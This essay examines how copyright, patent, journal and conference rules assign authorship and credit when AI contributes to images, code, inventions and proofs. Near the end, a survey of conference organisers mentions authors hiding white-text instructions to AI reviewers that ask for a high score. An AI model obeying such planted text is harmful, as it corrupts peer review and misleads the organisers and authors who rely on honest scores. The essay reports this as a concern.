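How well this comparison fits depends on whether Allen's choices shaped the images that followed. Midjourney shows four images for each prompt, so he saw about 2,500 from his 624 prompts. Twelve yes-or-no answers are enough to single out any one of 2,500 images, so choosing a favourite determines very little about a detailed picture. If each new set had kept the features of the image he liked best in the previous set, each choice would have been equivalent to two yes-or-no answers, and 624 choices would have added up to 1,248, about a hundred times as many. The result would then have owed much more to him. Midjourney mostly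 didn't carry features over, because each new prompt started from fresh random noise, though Allen also used a feature that made variations on an image he had picked. He had presumably also become better at wording prompts.

AI tools that change only what the user asks work more like the second way. Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* explains that, according to the Office, further advances might make prompted images copyrightable if they gave users enough control. More capable AI could therefore change which works qualify for copyright, in either direction, without any change in the law. The user's claim to be the author is stronger when the AI follows her detailed instructions exactly and weaker when it guesses what she wants from a single sentence.

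Allen's best argument is a comparison with photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court ruled that a photographer was the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, Allen says the Copyright Office applies a double standard, since photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part in the result. The government replies that Allen gave Midjourney ideas and the system made its own expressive choices.

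Both have a point. Photographers get copyright in holiday snapshots that took less thought than Allen's prompts. But a photographer knows what stepping to the left will cut from the frame, while a Midjourney user doesn't know what adding the word "baroque" will change. When people bring up Jackson Pollock's drip paintings, the Office similarly answers that Pollock still chose the colours and moved his own arm.

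Each side has asked the court to rule without a trial, and the case was still pending in late May 2026. Even if Allen loses, the rule will be hard to enforce. The Office examines about half a million applications a year, or 2,000 per working day, and relies on what applicants tell it. Allen's application didn't mention AI, and the Office found out he had used it because his prize had made the national news.

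### Characters that may belong to nobody

Some people gain if a work has no author. "Italian brainrot" is a set of AI-generated cartoon characters with mock-Italian names, popular with children around the world. NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) reports that one of the best known, a wooden figure called Tung Tung Sahur, took seven prompts to make. Facta's *La battaglia legale per l'Italian Brainrot potrebbe ridefinire la proprietà intellettuale* (2026) reports that a company that made a hit game with the characters has gone to court in California against the people who created them, arguing that the characters have no copyright and anyone may use them. In a separate case over trading cards, a judge in Genoa found in November 2026 that a ChatGPT session of six prompts didn't prove the creators had authored anything, according to The Tokyo Ticker's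 *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (2026).

Companies whose programmers use AI have the same problem with code. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that these companies are recording what their engineers contributed, keeping people involved in the most valuable projects and relying more on trade secrets. Trade secret protection doesn't require an author, but the owner must keep the material secret, so it can cover code on a company's own servers but not a picture in a brochure.

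At these companies, the copyright rule affects who does the work as well as who gets the rights. If a rival could legally copy the AI-written code for a valuable product, a company has a reason to pay a programmer to write part of it, however good the AI is. Hollywood studios have a similar reason to keep human writers, apart from their contract with the Writers Guild, because anyone could legally film a script that no person wrote.

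### Patents and the British exception

Patents protect inventions, so they can cover ideas that copyright doesn't. If an engineer thinks of a new clamp for hanging a walkway, describes it to an AI in detail and has the AI draw it, she is the clamp's inventor, even though the drawing may have no author.

The US Patent and Trademark Office also requires inventors to be human. Under its February 2024 guidance, the office assessed whether a person working with AI had contributed significantly to the invention, using factors that courts had developed to identify joint inventors. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025, reasoning that an AI can't be a joint inventor, so the test for joint inventors doesn't apply to one person using AI. It now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary test of conception, which is whether the person had formed a "definite and permanent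 idea" of the complete, working invention.

This works well for the engineer who thought of the clamp herself. If she had only asked for a stronger clamp and the AI had come up with the design, calling the AI a tool wouldn't settle who conceived it. If no person did, nobody can have a valid patent on it. She also couldn't disclaim the AI's part, as Allen could have, because that part is the invention. In practice she might get the patent anyway, since examiners normally presume that the named inventors are the right ones. The question would come up years later, if a competitor she had sued asked to see her prompts.

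British copyright law has dealt with works that have no human author since 1988. When a computer generates such a work, the law names as its author the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating it. Protection lasts 50 years from the year of creation, compared with the usual life plus 70. The three pictures of the library would probably fare like this:

| Picture | Author in the US | Author in the UK |
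|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Nobody | Whoever made the necessary arrangements |
| Hundreds of prompts | Nobody, in the Copyright Office's view | The architect if her choices were creative enough, otherwise whoever made the necessary arrangements |
| AI image edited by hand | The architect, for her changes only | The architect for her changes, and whoever made the necessary arrangements for the rest |

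It isn't certain that the architect made the arrangements. In 2006 an English judge ruled that the author of the images shown in a pool video game was the programmer, who had written the rules for producing them, not the player, who took the shots. By analogy, the company that built the AI might be the author of her picture. AI companies' terms usually give users whatever rights exist, so companies and users seldom need to dispute authorship. Some lawyers also doubt that a work with no human author can be original enough for British copyright, and the government has consulted on repealing the rule.

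In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court went further than the Copyright Office, without any such rule. It held that a man who had refined an AI image through his prompts and settings was the image's author, because those choices reflected his own taste.

These differences are unusually clean evidence for the institutional explanation, because the same software can produce the same picture in London, Beijing and Denver, and only the law determines whether it has an author. But they are evidence about rights and credit, not about how much of the work people give to AI. That amount may be the same for an architect in London as for one in Denver.

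### Why journals don't list AI as an author

A few research papers named ChatGPT as an author soon after its release in late 2022, and leading journals banned the practice within weeks. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the work's conception, design, data or analysis; helped write or revise the paper; approved the final version; and agreed to be accountable for the whole work. The committee excludes chatbots because they can't be responsible for the work's accuracy and integrity. Researchers must say how they used AI and take responsibility for the result.

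This reason applies however much the AI contributed, so a chatbot that found a new drug would get no more credit than one that corrected the spelling.

Journals arguably don't apply the reason consistently. They list researchers who died before publication and can't answer questions. In 2015, two teams of physicists published a measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 authors, few of whom could have defended the whole paper. Journals accept such papers because somebody on the list can answer for each part. That would also be true of a paper by two chemists and a chatbot, so the ban on chatbot authors seems to need another reason. The best one may be that credit does nothing for a chatbot. A dead researcher's family and colleagues care about her reputation, and she did the work partly hoping for credit.

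### An algorithm whose main ideas came from AI

The journals' rules assume that the people who answer for a paper also did most of the thinking. In November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper for which this wasn't true.

They solved a problem about minimum spanning trees. Suppose a company wants to connect four towns by cable. Linking A to B costs 1, B to C costs 2, A to C costs 3, C to D costs 4 and B to D costs 5. The cheapest network that connects all the towns, called the minimum spanning tree, uses the links that cost 1, 2 and 4, for a total of 7. A simple method for finding it goes through the links from cheapest to most expensive and skips any that would close a loop. It first has to sort the links by cost, which takes more than twice as long when the number of links doubles.

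Computer scientists wanted a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of links. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found one that makes random choices and achieves this on average. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle came extremely close without using randomness. Khanna, Putterman and Song closed the remaining gap. Their method may never save anyone time, because Chazelle's was already so close, but the question had been open for decades.

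Three researchers wrote that the main ideas in their work were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention", Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The AI was OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The researchers verified the argument, simplified it and made it clearer.

Verifying a proof like this can be hard, and a simpler proof is useful to researchers who want to apply its ideas to other problems. But mathematicians usually give most of the credit to whoever had the main idea. A colleague who checked and tidied someone else's proof would expect to be thanked in the acknowledgements, or perhaps listed as a junior co-author. Khanna, Putterman and Song are the only authors because journals and conferences don't list an AI as an author, though a person who made the same contribution would normally come first.

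Three experts have checked the proof and put their names to it, so the paper doesn't leave a responsibility gap. The credit they deserve is harder to judge. They deserve more if choosing the problem or recognising a correct proof took unusual skill, and less if fifty other groups could have given the same model the same problem, because being first would then be partly a matter of speed or luck.

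### A video and a limit of five

Theoretical computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and STOC is one of the most important. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its committee defends the experimental rules it adopted for 2027. The committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers, every submission is public and carries its authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work.

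The limit protects reviewers' time. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. The limit probably didn't reduce the total by much, because few researchers were likely to submit six papers.

Publishing submissions under their authors' names makes people more careful, because a careless paper can embarrass them even if the conference rejects it. But reviewers who know the authors' names can favour famous universities, and *Beyond Detection* (Chakravorti, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) cites ample evidence of this bias.

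The video is meant to show that at least one author understands the paper. It is a weak test, since an AI can write the script and nobody can interrupt with a question. A live interview would be better, but 20 minutes for each of 1,665 papers would take 555 hours, not counting preparation.

A group of theory faculty has proposed something similar for hiring, which Lance Fortnow (2026) discusses in *How Will We Judge?*. They urge hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. This should work better than the video because a committee interviews only a few people and can ask any question. A candidate who can explain why a proof fails without one of its assumptions probably understands it, even if they didn't come up with it.

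Papers from before July 2026 count in full, presumably because people did more of the thinking in them. The date is a rough substitute for knowing where a paper's ideas came from, and it favors researchers who had already published a lot. Someone who began a doctorate in 2025 may have only three papers that count, and will compete with people who have twenty.

### Origin, understanding or willingness to answer

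If each of these rules applied to the spanning-tree paper, they would give different answers about its three authors. (A bare algorithm usually can't get a US patent, so the second row supposes that it could.)

| Rule | What a person must have contributed | Khanna, Putterman and Song |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright | The expression | Authors of the text they wrote or reworked |
| US patents | The idea of the invention | Probably not the inventors |
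| Medical journals | Substantial work, writing, approval and accountability | Authors, if checking a proof counts as analysis |
| STOC 2027 | An explanation of the work | Eligible, if one of them can explain it on video |

An author's name used to be decent evidence that the person had produced the work, understood it and would answer for it, because someone who had worked out a proof nearly always understood it and would defend it. Now the name reliably shows only that someone is willing to answer for the paper. Readers know where the spanning-tree proof came from because its authors told them, and the byline would look the same if they hadn't.

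Researchers also have a reason to hide AI's role. If committees give less credit for AI's ideas, a researcher who discloses using them loses out to one who doesn't. Testing people's understanding avoids this problem, because hiding AI's role doesn't help anyone answer questions about a proof. It also gives young researchers a reason to learn the material. But it rewards skill at explaining ideas, and some fields may need people who can come up with new ones. That drawback may matter less if AI produces most of the new ideas.

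### Who may judge a paper

Conferences also have to decide how much of the reviewing AI may do. In autumn 2025, Chakravorti and colleagues interviewed 14 people who had helped run leading conferences on AI and on human-computer interaction. They also analysed 448 social media posts. Thirteen of the 14 interviewees broadly agreed that a reviewer may use AI to correct grammar, organise her thoughts or shorten a rambling review, but that a person should judge whether the paper is new, sound and worth accepting.

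Some of their reasons were about capability. One interviewee had received a review that recommended rejecting her paper and described it as a study of children with ADHD. The paper never mentioned ADHD, and she suspected that an AI had made this up. Another had used AI-drafted summaries of reviewers' discussions and could not tell the system to ignore a terrible review. A third warned that authors can use white text to hide instructions to AI reviewers, such as a request for a high score.

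But the people Chakravorti and colleagues interviewed also defended the line on grounds of accountability. A reviewer has to stand behind her judgement and explain it to the authors, and interviewees thought handing the judgement to AI would undermine this. If they mean this, the line should stay where it is even when AI becomes a better judge.

That is hard to test while AI is still poor at the task. In *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI systems that evaluate research and found them weak at assessing novelty, one of the judgements the interviewees wanted to keep. The pressure to hand such judgements to AI is already strong. One AI researcher described a conference with almost 40,000 submissions, where it was hard to find three human reviewers for each paper. He suggested that the third reviewer could be an AI that writes comments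 but gives no ratings, which would save almost 40,000 human reviews and leave the scores to people.

Nine of the 14 complained that conferences' rules on AI were unclear, and some thought the vagueness was deliberate. "Nobody really wants to be the one making that definitive decision," one said, because someone would have to take responsibility if it turned out to be wrong. Reviewers then have to guess what they're allowed to do, and senior reviewers have to look for AI-written reviews without knowing what counts as a violation. Senior reviewers used to treat a long review as a sign of careful work, but AI can now write one in seconds.
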